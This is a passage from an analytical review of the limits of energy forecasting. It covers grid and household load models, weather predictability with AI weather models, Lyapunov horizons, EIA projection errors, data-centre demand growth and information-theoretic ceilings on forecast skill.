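TimesFM's error was 2.8 times as large at 24 hours as at one hour for demand, 2.1 times as large for wind and 1.7 times as large for solar. In a random walk, the error would be 4.9 times as large.

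Dividing errors by peak output makes wind look easier to forecast than it is. If a wind farm's average output is 35% of its peak, an error of 3.8% of the peak is 11% of the average. For a zone whose average demand is 60% of its peak, an error of 2.8% of the peak is 4.7% of the average. The best model also depends on the error measure. For day-ahead solar forecasts, a network called TimeXer had a slightly higher mean absolute error than TimesFM but a much lower RMSE (5.8% compared with 7.0%), so it made fewer large errors.

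A grid operator could probably forecast day-ahead demand with an error below 2.8%. In the main tests, the networks received only recent values of the series. The longest input any of the foundation models accepts, 1,024 values, covers only three and a half days at five-minute intervals. The inputs therefore included neither data from the same day of the previous week nor a label for the weekday, which may be why the demand error more than doubled between six and 24 hours.

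Adding weather data lowered the day-ahead error of the five newer networks that Za'ter and Hodge tested this way by 6% to 11% for solar, 8% to 10% for wind and 5% to 7% for demand. The two older networks, including the LSTM, hardly improved, and TimesFM cannot use weather data. These gains probably understate the value of a good weather forecast. The solar and wind output figures were calculated from weather data, so a network given the next day's actual sunlight and wind could have reproduced them almost exactly.

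The study is weak evidence on whether wind or solar is harder to forecast. In the day-ahead results, wind's mean absolute error is 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points higher than solar's for all ten networks and all five amounts of training data. Two different energy sources are unlikely to produce such a regular gap. Za'ter and Hodge also give no error for a simple benchmark, such as yesterday's value at the same time, so a reader cannot calculate the networks' skill.

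The choice of network seems to matter less for demand forecasts when all the candidates are modern. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (2026) compares five designs at six US grid operators, on forecasts 24 to 168 hours ahead. PatchTST, a transformer, had the lowest percentage error in 15 of the 30 comparisons, and two state space models together had the lowest in 14.

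### Forecasts for single households

A single home's electricity use is much harder to forecast than a city's. Neupane tested 24 forecasting methods on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, using data from May 2020 to June 2025. Each Sunday for 48 weeks in the last year of the data, Neupane used every method to forecast each home's daily use over the next 30 days.

The table shows the skill of four of them, measured by mean absolute error against a seasonal-naive forecast with a weekly cycle. The last two columns are averages over all days in the period.

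| Method | Day 1 | Days 1 to 7 | Days 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, a foundation model | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Average of seven models | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Exponential smoothing | 24% | 21% | 18% |
| No change | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Chronos-2 was the most accurate method one day ahead, although it had not been trained on data from these homes. Its lead over exponential smoothing, a decades-old method that gives more weight to recent values, was small.

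Most of this skill may come from a weak benchmark. If a home's daily use is a steady level plus independent noise, the seasonal-naive error is √2 times the error from always forecasting that level, as with the no-change benchmark for bond returns. Forecasting the level would then give a skill of 29% without predicting which days will be high or low. The best models reached 25%, and their forecasts were nearly flat lines at about the recent level. One of the tree-based models relied mainly on the average of the last seven days.

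A home's level of electricity use changes slowly, so the forecasts lost accuracy slowly too. For the average of seven models, the error rose by 30% from day 1 to day 30. It peaked on days 5, 12, 19 and 26, which were all Fridays, the main day of the Iraqi weekend and the hardest day to predict.

The best models' forecasts of a home's daily electricity use were off by about 5.5 kWh, or roughly 30%, over the first week. Their R-squared of about 0.64 is partly due to pooling 38 homes whose typical use varies fivefold.

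The largest errors came when the weather changed. Forecasts made on 24 November 2024 were among the most accurate of the year. Those made a week later had more than twice the error because families had started heating their homes. Every method missed the change, including those that used weather data.

The weather data behind that failure may be faulty, so it doesn't prove that weather data are useless for forecasting household demand. Neupane found that on 68% of dates, at least one temperature figure exactly matched those of two or more other dates, to a precision that makes coincidence very unlikely. These dates form three blocks of about a year each, and the last block covers nearly the whole test period. Somebody may have filled gaps in the record by copying one year's weather. If so, the models received weather from the wrong year, which would explain why none of the seven models tested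 with and without weather data improved with it.

### Why averaging lowers the error

One family's late dinner has little to do with another family's holiday, so many individual surprises cancel in a large group. Other errors affect everybody at once, such as a heatwave that arrives a day early. Suppose each of n customers has an independent error a and a shared error c, both as a share of average use. The relative error for the whole group is then

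relative error = √(a² / n + c²)

As the number of customers grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting* (2014) fits a law of this kind to data from nearly 200,000 homes and commercial buildings, using several forecasting methods and horizons.

*Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) gives figures for day-ahead forecasts of customers of PG&E, a Californian utility. The error levels off at 6.47%, and the "critical load" is 85 kWh. If this is the size at which the independent and shared errors are equal, the formula implies the following:

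| Average use of the group | Day-ahead error |
|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 60% |
| 10 kWh | 20% |
| 85 kWh | 9.2% |
| 1,000 kWh | 6.7% |
| 10,000 kWh | 6.5% |

Almost all the benefit of adding customers comes from the first megawatt-hour. The 6.47% that the source calls "irreducible" is the error that remains however many customers are added, though a better weather forecast or model could still reduce it.

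Combining wind or solar plants also reduces the forecast error, but by less, because neighbouring plants share much of their weather. If the errors of n equally large plants have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the percentage error of their combined output is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of a single plant. With 125 plants and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 0.55, so TimesFM's day-ahead error of 3.8% for a typical Texas wind farm would fall to about 2.1% for all the farms combined.

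Averaging should help less at longer horizons. An hour ahead, a forecaster may mistime a gust or a cloud at one plant, but this won't affect the error at a plant 300 km away. A week ahead, the forecast may misplace a whole storm, causing similar errors at all the plants in its path. If the correlation between errors rose to 0.7, the factor for the 125 plants would be 0.84.

### Solar power's known daily cycle

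Solar output is a plant's clear-sky output multiplied by a factor for clouds. The sun's position at any minute is predictable years ahead, so the clear-sky output is known and only the cloud factor is uncertain. Wind speed also has a daily pattern in many places, but that pattern is much weaker than solar's, and the wind can drop at any hour.

A simple example shows how much the known daily cycle contributes to solar forecast skill. Suppose clear-sky output follows half a sine wave over 12 hours of daylight, with a peak of 100. Actual output is clear-sky output multiplied by an unpredictable cloud factor with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Over the whole day, a forecast of 0.7 times clear-sky output has an RMSE of 12.5, while output has a standard deviation of about 29.7, mostly because of the difference between night and midday. The forecast therefore has an R-squared of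 0.82 and a correlation of 0.91 with the outcome, and it would do just as well a month ahead if the days were equally long.

Much of the high correlation in published solar forecasts, such as LSTNet's 0.89 at four hours, may come from the position of the sun. A fairer benchmark uses the clear-sky output and assumes that the present cloud factor will continue. Errors averaged over the whole day include the night, when the error is zero. If half the hours are dark, a published solar error of 3.7% means an average of 7.4% during daylight.

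Without information about the coming weather, a wind forecaster can give only the average for the season and hour. The correlation between forecast and outcome therefore falls close to zero after about two weeks, while for solar it levels off at a high value.

### Why weather forecasts have a limit

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and that estimate always contains small errors. If these errors doubled every two days, whatever their size, halving the initial error would extend every forecast by two days, and better instruments could in principle extend forecasts without limit.

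The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small atmospheric motions grow much faster than errors in large ones. An error about a gust of wind soon becomes an error about a cloud, then a thunderstorm, and finally a whole weather system. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, smaller initial errors grow faster, which sets a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

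The limit follows from adding up the time an error takes at each scale. Suppose an error needs six days to spread from large storms to the weather pattern of a continent, and that each smaller step takes 60% as long as the next larger one. The total is

6 + 3.6 + 2.2 + 1.3 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.6) = 15 days

Better observations remove errors from the smaller scales, but each improvement extends the forecast by less than the previous one. Forecasts last 11.8 days when errors begin three steps down in scale, and 13.1 days when they begin four steps down. They cannot extend beyond 15 days, however small the initial error.

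The familiar two-week limit on weather prediction is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the limit.

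Later estimates are only a little longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study which found that cutting initial errors to a tenth of today's would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In detailed simulations, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting points cancels some of the random error, and these averages have shown skill up to about 23 days. These figures are for the weather at particular times. A season's average conditions can be partly predictable for longer because the ocean changes more slowly.

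### AI weather models and the two-week limit

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test the two-week limit.

Researchers made a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given day and compared it with what happened. They then calculated which changes to the starting values would have made the forecast more accurate, and repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020.

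After ten days, the tuned forecasts had an error 86% lower than the ordinary ones. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days, the predicted pressure patterns kept a correlation above 0.6 with the actual departures from normal for 27.5 days. Meteorologists commonly treat 0.6 as the threshold for a useful forecast.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the tuning requires knowing the following weeks' weather, so the results are mostly in-sample. But forecasts tuned on only the first 14 days stayed more accurate than the ordinary ones until about day 30, so the benefit extended beyond the fitted period. The changes to the starting values were about as large as the normal errors in reconstructing such values.

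It is unclear whether the tuning corrected the description of the atmosphere or compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting values to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21% after four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting values alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by about as much. A better fit in hindsight therefore doesn't show that the tuned starting values are closer to the true state of the atmosphere.

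In the follow-up, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting values and the model together, but accepted a change to the starting values only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Changes that help two differently built models are more likely to correct real errors in the starting values than to compensate for one model's faults, though the models could still share some faults because both learned from the same kind of data.

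AI models also lack the butterfly effect, which makes their success in hindsight harder to interpret. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that very small errors grow slowly in these models, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the error. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent probabilistic models, where errors spread to larger scales but tiny errors grow too slowly at first.

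Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, much as in physics-based models, and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. AI models seem to forecast well partly because they learn the typical effect of small motions on large ones without following each small motion and its errors.

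Vonich and Hakim suggest another interpretation, that small errors in the real atmosphere may only weakly affect large weather patterns. If that is right, the true limit of weather prediction could be well beyond two weeks. But results from an AI model without fast error growth cannot show whether this is true, because the model may be easier to steer towards a known outcome than the atmosphere would be. Nobody has yet found a way to identify the tuned starting values in advance, so the weather's contribution to error in power forecasts still levels off after about two weeks.

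### Forecast horizons from chaos theory

Some engineers have tried to calculate a similar limit for electricity demand, wind and solar output directly from their past values. They use the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which measures how fast two nearly identical states of a system move apart. If λ is positive, a small initial error δ grows on average to δ × e^(λt) after time t. When Δ is the largest error the user can accept, the forecast stays useful for

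T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

An error that doubles every five days has a λ of 0.139 per day. If the user can accept an error ten times the initial one, T is 16.6 days. The formula sets no upper limit on T, because each halving of the initial error adds five days. Lorenz thought this assumption of steady doubling was too optimistic for the atmosphere.

*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (Almomani and Ajjarapu, 2026) reviews 42 publications that apply these ideas to forecasting. The table lists some of the published exponents and the time an error would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

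| Series | λ per step | Time for an error to grow 2.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| Daily peak demand, Tunisia | 0.032 | 31 days |
| Hourly electricity price, New England | 0.027 to 0.032 | 31 to 37 hours |
| Daily solar output, Morocco | 0.238 | 4 days |
| Rooftop solar output | 0.00009 | about 10,700 steps |
| Wind speed, six datasets | 0.05 to 0.077 | 13 to 20 steps |

Several of these results are doubtful. Almomani and Ajjarapu report a horizon of about three days for Tunisian demand, although their formula gives 31 days. The longer figure is also hard to believe, because it implies that errors in forecasting demand double only every 22 days, far more slowly than errors in forecasting the weather that drives it. For rooftop solar, the horizon of 10,700 steps would be 74 days if each step lasts ten minutes, and nobody can forecast clouds that far ahead. Almomani and Ajjarapu suspect that the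 tiny exponent behind this figure reflects the regular daily cycle or a numerical fault.

The horizon from the same data is also longer if the user accepts more error. For New England prices, the review gives 12 to 20 hours "for typical market error ratios". With the published exponents, those ratios allow the error to grow by only about 40% to 90%.

A more basic problem is that the usual methods can give a positive exponent for a series with no chaos. They compare pairs of past moments when the series looked almost the same and measure how quickly the paths that followed diverge. In a random series the paths diverge too, because different shocks follow each moment.

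In an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95 and shocks of size σ, values at two different times that differ by 0.5σ will typically differ by 3.6σ ten steps later. The gap grows at an average rate of about 0.2 per step, similar to several published Lyapunov exponents for wind. But the true exponent of this series is −0.05, because two copies that receive the same shocks move 5% closer together at every step. Forecast errors in this series come entirely from new shocks, so a more accurate starting value would barely reduce them.

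Researchers can check for this mistake with surrogate data. They generate random series with the same spread and the same dependence on past values as the real series, estimate the exponent of each, and see whether the real series' exponent stands out from the rest. Almomani and Ajjarapu found that only one of the 42 publications, the study of New England prices, did this. They also find it suspicious that none of the 42 reports a negative exponent, since this suggests that researchers expected to find chaos and did not test for it properly.

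In the Tunisian study, the estimated exponent rose after 2000, as more people bought air conditioners. This may show that demand became harder to forecast, as it should when it depends more on the weather, but the estimate could also have risen because the series became noisier.

For electricity demand, the horizon formula cannot be a rigorous upper bound for every forecasting method, although Almomani and Ajjarapu describe it as one. Most of the variation in demand follows the time of day and the calendar, so a forecaster can predict a year ahead, far beyond any horizon in the table, that demand on a given date will be higher at six in the evening than at three in the morning.

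## Energy demand years ahead

A forecaster in 2007 could have predicted the daily and seasonal shape of US electricity demand in 2021 quite well, but the yearly total was much harder. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected in 2007 that electricity sales would reach 4,580 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2021. Actual sales were 3,795 TWh, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), so the projection was 21% too high. Correlation would not reveal this kind of error, because it does not depend on a forecast's level or scale.

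Total energy demand depends on economic growth, energy prices, the efficiency of equipment and new uses of electricity. None of these follows a cycle, and their effects tend to last. A closed steelworks rarely reopens the next year, and a household that buys an efficient refrigerator keeps it for a long time. Because equipment lasts for years, demand changes slowly and next year's total is easy to forecast, but the changes add up over a decade and make longer forecasts harder.

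### A stable trend or a random walk

Suppose demand has been growing by 2% a year and a recession reduces it to 98 in a year when forecasters expected 102. In a stable-trend model, demand returns to its old path, so the forecast for the next year is 104. In a random walk with drift, growth resumes from the new level, so the forecast is 100.

The table shows the typical forecast error under each model when the yearly shock has a standard deviation of 2%. The first two columns of errors assume the forecaster knows the average growth rate. In the third, the forecaster estimates it from 20 years of data. In the last, the forecaster knows today's growth rate, but it typically shifts by half a percentage point each year.

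| Years ahead | Stable trend | Random walk with drift | Random walk, estimated growth | Random walk, shifting growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 11.7% |

The models have almost the same error one year ahead, but at ten years the error in the last column is nearly six times that of the stable trend. Estimating the stable trend from 20 years of data would raise its ten-year error only to 2.5%.

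### The "NERC fan" after 1973

Before the oil crisis of 1973, US electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it in a decade. Growth then slowed sharply. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) began publishing the utilities' combined forecasts in 1974, and each year's forecast showed slower growth than the one before. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like the ribs of a fan, which is how *The NERC Fan* (Nelson and Peck, 1985) got its title.

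The second column below gives the ten-year growth forecasts that NREL, a US government energy laboratory, published in a review of the period. The third shows what demand would be after ten years if it started at 100 and grew at that rate. The last column gives the forecasts of a simple rule, which predicts that growth will equal its average over the previous ten years. The calculation assumes that actual growth fell from 7% to 2.5% at the start of 1974 and stayed there.

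| Year of forecast | NERC forecast, per year | Demand after ten years | Ten-year average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 174 | 5.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 148 | 4.3% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 134 | 3.4% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 128 | 2.5% |
| 1992 | 2.0% | 122 | 2.5% |

If demand grew by 2.5% a year, the 1977 forecast would be 36% too high after ten years. The rule of giving the last ten years equal weight follows the actual forecasts closely until 1984. Utilities adjusted about as slowly as this rule does, though that doesn't show they used it.

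Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, used simple models as benchmarks to examine whether forecasters should have better predicted the slowdown in electricity demand growth. A forecaster in 1975 had seen only a year or two of slow growth and could reasonably have blamed the recession. By 1980 that explanation was much weaker. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study by the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, suggests that utilities failed to foresee the economic slowdown and either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

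The errors later changed direction. By the early 1990s, demand had exceeded the forecasts and utilities had stopped lowering them, according to NREL. The EIA's projections from the mid-1990s were also too low, with the 1994 edition underestimating sales in 2000 by 9%.

### Flat demand after 2007

US electricity sales were 3,765 TWh in 2007 and only 0.8% higher in 2021. Forecasters had expected the growth of earlier decades to continue. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues compared the long-term forecasts of twelve utilities in the western United States with actual demand. Most had overestimated growth in both total use and peak demand, largely because they had expected too much economic growth.

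The EIA's 2007 projection had the same problem. It assumed that the economy would grow by 2.95% a year to 2021, but it grew by 1.67%. The EIA also projected that electricity sales would grow by about 1.4% a year, roughly half as fast as the economy. If that ratio had held, the weaker economy would have reduced sales growth to about 0.8%. Sales actually grew by 0.2% a year, so slower economic growth explains only about half of the error.

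EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also attributes the overestimates of energy use to new efficiency standards for appliances, vehicles and buildings, and to the economy's shift towards activities that need less energy. The EIA's main projection assumes that current laws stay the same, so it leaves out future efficiency standards. That makes it useful for judging the effect of a proposed law, but less useful as a forecast.

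### The EIA's record by horizon and quantity

The 2022 review lists the electricity sales that each edition since 1994 projected for each year. The next table summarises the errors at four horizons. The horizons are counted from the first year in each projection, which is usually the year before the edition's date. A positive average means the projections were too high.

| Years after the first projected year | Editions | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | RMSE |
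|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | −0.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 24 | +2.0% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 19 | +6.2% | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| 15 | 14 | +12.3% | 12.3% | 17.1% |

The standard deviation is more than five times as large at ten years as at one, whereas independent yearly shocks would have made it about three times as large. This near-proportional increase suggests that the EIA's main difficulty was forecasting the growth rate, as in the last column of the earlier table. But the editions overlap heavily, and many of them made the same mistake about the years after 2007.

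A no-change forecast gives a sense of how much skill the projections had. For the 18 editions from 1995 to 2012, repeating the last full year's sales would have had an RMSE of 10.9% at the ten-year horizon, compared with 10.5% for the EIA. This near tie hides two very different periods:

| Editions | EIA: RMSE at ten years | No change: RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1999 | 5.3% | 18.1% |
| 2000 to 2012 | 12.0% | 6.2% |

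The EIA's forecasts were far more accurate than a no-change forecast while demand was growing, but far less accurate after growth stopped. Nobody in 2000 had a good reason to forecast zero growth, so the no-change forecast's later success was mostly luck.

Errors also differ widely between quantities. The next table averages the absolute errors over all editions and horizons in the 2022 review.

| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
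|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Natural gas use | 8.9% | 55% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Petroleum use | 10.5% | 73% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% |
| Electricity price, adjusted for inflation | 9.8% | 32% |
| Imported crude oil price, adjusted for inflation | 45.6% | 33% |

Total energy use is easier to forecast than the use of a single fuel, because power companies can switch between fuels. When cheap shale gas replaced coal, the EIA's projections for coal were much too high, but total energy use changed far less. Oil prices were the least predictable quantity in the table, with a typical error of a factor of about 2.2 in either direction at the ten-year horizon.

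The EIA publishes standard deviations by horizon, which leave out any error that all editions share. For solar power, the standard deviation at ten years is 6%, although all six projections it covers were 81% to 95% too low. The EIA had assumed that tax credits would expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending them, and solar panel prices fell faster than expected.

The size and direction of the average error also depend on when the review was done. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* (2014), the average error for electricity sales was 4.9%, and 54% of the projections were too high, so the projections looked almost unbiased. Both figures rose in the later review, which added more years of flat demand and more long-range projections.

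### Data centres and the return of growth

US electricity use has grown by an average of 2.1% a year over the last five years, after about 15 nearly flat years, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). Data centres, particularly those for AI, are a major reason, and forecasters have quickly raised their estimates of demand.

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has made some of the largest revisions. S&P Global (2026) reports that for nearly a decade, PJM generally expected electricity generation to grow by less than 60 TWh over the following ten years. Its forecasts since 2022 average more than 294 TWh of growth, and its 2026 forecast is almost 582 TWh.

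In that forecast, PJM (2026) expects summer peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts (GW) in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036. PJM noted in a review of 2025 that the region's record of 165 GW dates from 2006. The new forecast is lower than the previous one up to 2032, by 2.6% for 2028, because PJM now examines planned data centres more strictly and expects less demand from electric vehicles. But Utility Dive reports that expected growth over ten years has increased from 3.1% to 3.6% a year.

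The extra 582 TWh a year averages 66 GW, about the same as the rise in the summer peak. PJM therefore expects nearly all the growth to come from demand that runs day and night. Average demand would rise from 62% of the peak to 74%, so even the daily and seasonal shape of demand could change considerably over ten years.

Early results show that demand from data centres can also exceed the forecasts. PJM (2026) compared its January 2025 forecast for large new customers, mostly data centres, with their actual demand in July 2025. In the four zones with published figures for both, these customers used 8,167 megawatts (MW), 8% more than the forecast of 7,566 MW. In the Dominion zone, which includes northern Virginia's cluster of data centres, demand was 12% above the forecast. The forecast looked only six months ahead, and most of the buildings already existed, so this is weak evidence about forecasts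 for 2036.

National forecasts disagree even more. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF expects US data centres to need about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports an estimate of 194 GW for 2035, 83% higher than the roughly 106 GW the same firm had forecast the previous December.

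If data centres used 70% of BNEF's 118 GW on average, they would consume about 720 TWh in 2030. In the EIA's baseline, data-centre servers use only about 445 TWh in 2050, and in its high-demand case they use 818 TWh. Part of the difference arises because the EIA counts only the servers and not their cooling. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, points to obstacles that could hold back growth, including local opposition, limited energy supply and doubts about the AI business.

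The EIA's short-term forecasts have been much steadier. In January 2026 it expected US electricity use to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027 (OK Energy Today, *EIA—Data Centers fuel strongest 4-year growth in US electricity demand*, 2026). By September it expected 2% in both years (Walton, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, 2026). Both forecasts imply total growth of about 4% over the two years, so only the timing had changed. In November the EIA expected electricity generation, a slightly different measure, to rise by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027, again about 4% in total (EconoTimes, *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027*, 2026).

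### Duplicate and speculative requests

Utilities learn about future data centres mainly from developers who ask for a grid connection. A developer who wants to build one data centre may apply to several utilities and choose the one that can connect it first. Others apply before they have land, money or a customer.

Suppose ten developers each plan one 500 MW data centre and apply to the same three utilities. Each utility receives requests for 5,000 MW, and the three together count 15,000 MW, although the developers will build only 5,000 MW. If each developer chooses a utility at random, each utility can expect 1,667 MW, with a standard deviation of 745 MW. So even a utility that knows about the duplication has a typical error of 45% of its forecast. If the three compared their lists, they could forecast the total exactly, but they still wouldn't know where the data centres would go.

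In a survey of more than 600 senior electricity executives by the consultancy Capgemini, 67% said that such "phantom" requests had made demand harder to predict. IANS's *AI-driven data centres make power demand prediction harder* (2026) also puts the share of requests that never materialise at 19%. Utilities cannot simply reduce their totals by a fifth, because the share varies between places and over time, and nobody yet knows what will happen to the most recent requests.

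PJM's *Large load adjustment requests summary* (2025) explains how the operator tries to filter these requests. Only projects with firm commitments, such as a construction contract, affect the auctions in which PJM secures enough power plants. PJM also assumes that a data centre takes at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility has evidence for another figure. A request for 1,000 MW therefore usually adds at most 700 MW to the forecast. If data centres used 85% of their capacity, their demand would be 21% higher than PJM assumed.

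As a further check, PJM compares the regional total with national projections. Its region had about 40% of US data centres in 2025, and PJM considers growth of up to about 30 GW there by 2030 plausible. If the region's share stayed the same, that would mean about 75 GW of growth nationwide. This check can catch duplicate requests, but it fails if the national projections rely on inflated requests.

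Poor forecasts can leave customers paying for power plants and lines that nobody needs. In September 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to improve demand forecasting. EPSA, which represents power producers, welcomed the bill in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026).

### Ranges and scenarios

With errors this large, a single figure for demand in ten or twenty years can mislead planners. *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (2026), a report by the industry group ESIG, calls scenario planning essential. A scenario shows what would happen under certain assumptions, such as fast growth in data centres. A forecast interval also comes with a probability of containing the outcome, such as 80%.

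The EIA warns that its scenarios are not predictions and that its baseline is not necessarily the most likely case. In its 2026 outlook, electricity use grows by 0.9% to 1.6% a year, reaching 25% to 49% above the 2025 level by 2050. The ends of that range are only about 9% from its midpoint. But the EIA's past projections had a typical error of 17% after only 15 years, so anyone who reads the scenarios as a forecast interval will be far too confident.

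Outcomes have sometimes fallen outside past scenarios. In the review published in March 2026, the EIA found that natural gas production in some years exceeded even the scenario with the most abundant supply. Coal use fell faster than in most scenarios. Oil production generally stayed between the high and low supply scenarios.

Planners can also build a range from past forecast errors. If the EIA's ten-year electricity projections have typically been off by 10%, the range could run from 10% below the latest projection to 10% above it. Lynn Kaack and colleagues reported in 2017 that ranges based on past errors described the uncertainty in the EIA's projections better than its scenarios did.

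Ranges based on past forecast errors can still fail when growth changes. By early 2007, the EIA could check the ten-year projections from its 1994, 1995 and 1996 editions, and all three had been about 8% too low. A range based on those errors would have put 2016 sales above the projection, but they were 13% below it.

A range can also cover the wrong source of uncertainty. PJM runs its demand model with 403 weather scenarios based on the years 1994 to 2024. These show how much a heatwave could raise the 2036 peak, but not what happens if developers build only half of the expected data centres.

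Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, recommend that utilities put more effort into managing uncertain demand than into more complex forecasting methods. For example, a utility could add capacity in small stages and approve each one only when demand has grown enough to require it.

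## The limit on what any forecasting model can achieve

A simple probability forecast gives a range for demand in 2036 and the probability that demand will fall within it. A complete one assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Such forecasts let us define the limit exactly, as the best expected score any method could reach at a given horizon with a given set of information.

### The ceiling under logarithmic scoring

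Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The penalty, measured in units called nats, is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.61 if it was 1%.

Suppose a town has high electricity demand on half of all evenings and low demand on the rest. A weather report at noon indicates which it will be and is right 90% of the time. The table compares three ways of forecasting the evening's demand.

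| Probability given to the outcome that the report indicates | Average penalty | Gain over the long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignoring the report) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.470 | 0.224 |

The largest possible gain is 0.368 nats, the mutual information between the evening's demand and the report. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, and it is zero when the two are independent. The overconfident forecaster in the last row has the same information but achieves only about three fifths of the possible gain.

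The same limit holds for any outcome and any information set. Let m be the long-run probability of the outcome that occurs, p its true probability given the information, and q the probability that the forecaster gave it. The gain over the long-run distribution is ln(q/m), which splits into two parts:

ln(q/m) = ln(p/m) − ln(p/q)

The first part, averaged over all outcomes and all states of the information, is the mutual information. The second part does not depend on the long-run distribution, and its average cannot be negative. This follows because ln x is never more than x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) is at most the sum of p × (q/p − 1) over all outcomes. That sum equals the sum of q minus the sum of p, or 1 − 1 = 0. The average gain therefore cannot exceed the mutual information, and equals it only when q = p. For a continuous quantity such as a price, probability densities replace probabilities.

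Timothy DelSole proposed mutual information as a measure of average predictability in climate science in 2004, and Catt developed its implications for forecasting in general. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, also interpret mutual information as the extra rate at which an investor's wealth can grow by using the forecast. If somebody offered even odds on the town's demand every evening, the best strategy would be to stake 80% of one's wealth on the more likely outcome. Wealth would then typically grow by a factor of e^0.368, or 1.44, per bet.

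### Converting nats to R-squared

If the outcome and the information are jointly normal, the mutual information depends only on the R-squared of the best forecast:

mutual information = −½ ln(1 − R²)

The lowest possible relative error, √(1 − R²), is then e raised to minus the mutual information. For an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95, the best R-squared at h steps is 0.95²ʰ, which gives these ceilings:

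| Steps ahead | Mutual information | Highest R-squared | Lowest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 nats | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.22 nats | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.024 nats | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Catt's text gives larger values of mutual information for this series, more than 0.5 nats up to 10 steps and more than 0.1 beyond 30. These values contradict Catt's own formula, which gives less than 0.5 nats after four steps and less than 0.1 after 16.

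When the mutual information is small, knowing the information set hardly changes the probability of any event. By Pinsker's inequality, the average change is at most the square root of half the mutual information. This limit is 11 percentage points at 30 steps and about 3 points for monthly stock returns with an R-squared of 0.43%.

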